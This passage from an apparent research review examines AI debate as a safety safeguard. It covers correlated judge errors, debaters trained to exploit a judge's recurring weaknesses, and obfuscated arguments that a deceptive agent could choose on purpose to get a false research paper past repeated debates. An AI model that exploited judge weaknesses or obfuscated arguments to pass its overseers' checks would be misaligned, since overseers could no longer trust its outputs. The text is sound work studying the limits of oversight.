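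Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out during training, so systematic errors are the main concern. More judges help only if they make different mistakes. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-model juries assessed 89.61% of answers correctly, 0.06 percentage points more than the best single model. If three judges that were each 89% accurate erred independently, a majority vote would be right about 97% of the time, but the models' mistakes overlapped too much for voting to remove them. People may gain more from voting, since groups in Carro and colleagues' study improved from 45.8% to 65.3% when they weighted their votes. But when similar judges discussed the question first, a minority switched to the majority's answer more often when the minority was right than when it was wrong.

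This weakens the safety case's safeguard of accepting the agent's research paper only if it survives several debates. A false paper with an independent 10% chance of surviving each of five debates would survive all five once in 100,000 times, but a false paper that exploits a mistake the judge always makes would survive every time.

Training may also teach debaters to exploit such mistakes. Kenton and colleagues found that reward from a language-model judge carried over to new questions better than reward from checking answers. They suggest that this is because the judge's weaknesses are similar across questions, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to each problem. If so, a debater that finds one weakness can use it on many questions.

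### Good averages and the hardest questions

Roughly meeting the conditions is arguably enough in practice. In Kenton and colleagues' main experiment, the judge could solve only about two thirds of the problems itself and the critic had to be brief, yet the solver's accuracy held at around 75%. When they weakened the judge further, letting the solver reply to the critique almost made up for it. They also told the solver to give wrong answers and, in one version, told the critic to mislead the judge. Training overrode the solver's instruction, and its accuracy recovered to about its usual peak, although they call this a mild test. Elasky and colleagues found that where debate helped, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers without rejecting noticeably more right ones. If a system can tolerate occasional mistakes, such improvements are useful even without a proof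 of equilibrium.

Buhl and colleagues add that people may be less likely to miss severe errors, so the errors that remain could be harmless. This is possible, but they give no evidence for it, and their own argument about sabotage assumes the opposite.

The opposing argument is that the remaining failures would be concentrated where people most need help, and a good average would hide them. Elasky and colleagues' results suggest that this would begin where the critic is no better than the judge at recognising a wrong answer, because debate stopped helping there. Debate still helped a great deal on logic puzzles that were very hard for the judges, one of which solved only 12.5% of them alone. Debate can therefore help with a question that is too hard for the judge, but if the question is also too hard for the critic, the judge has no basis for deciding. Obfuscated arguments rely on questions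 of this kind, and a deceptive agent could choose such questions on purpose.

The evidence on this is thin. Arcadia Alignment saw similar patterns on questions that its debater usually failed and on a more random selection, which counts slightly against a sharp drop. But the more random selection left out every question that the debater never solved. Guan and Hou wanted to test resistance to obfuscation but included no arguments with hidden flaws, and their debates were too shallow for the problem to arise. The experiments that trained or optimised debaters also used tasks with known answers, which the researchers needed to measure accuracy, but debate is meant for tasks without known answers.

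Present evidence suggests that meeting the conditions approximately can be enough to raise average accuracy on checkable tasks. It doesn't show that agents reach the much lower failure rates that the prover-estimator theorem requires, and we can't tell from an average whether failures are concentrated on certain questions. A more informative experiment would group questions by how well the critic can judge them, plant flaws that neither debater can find, and report the error rate for each group.
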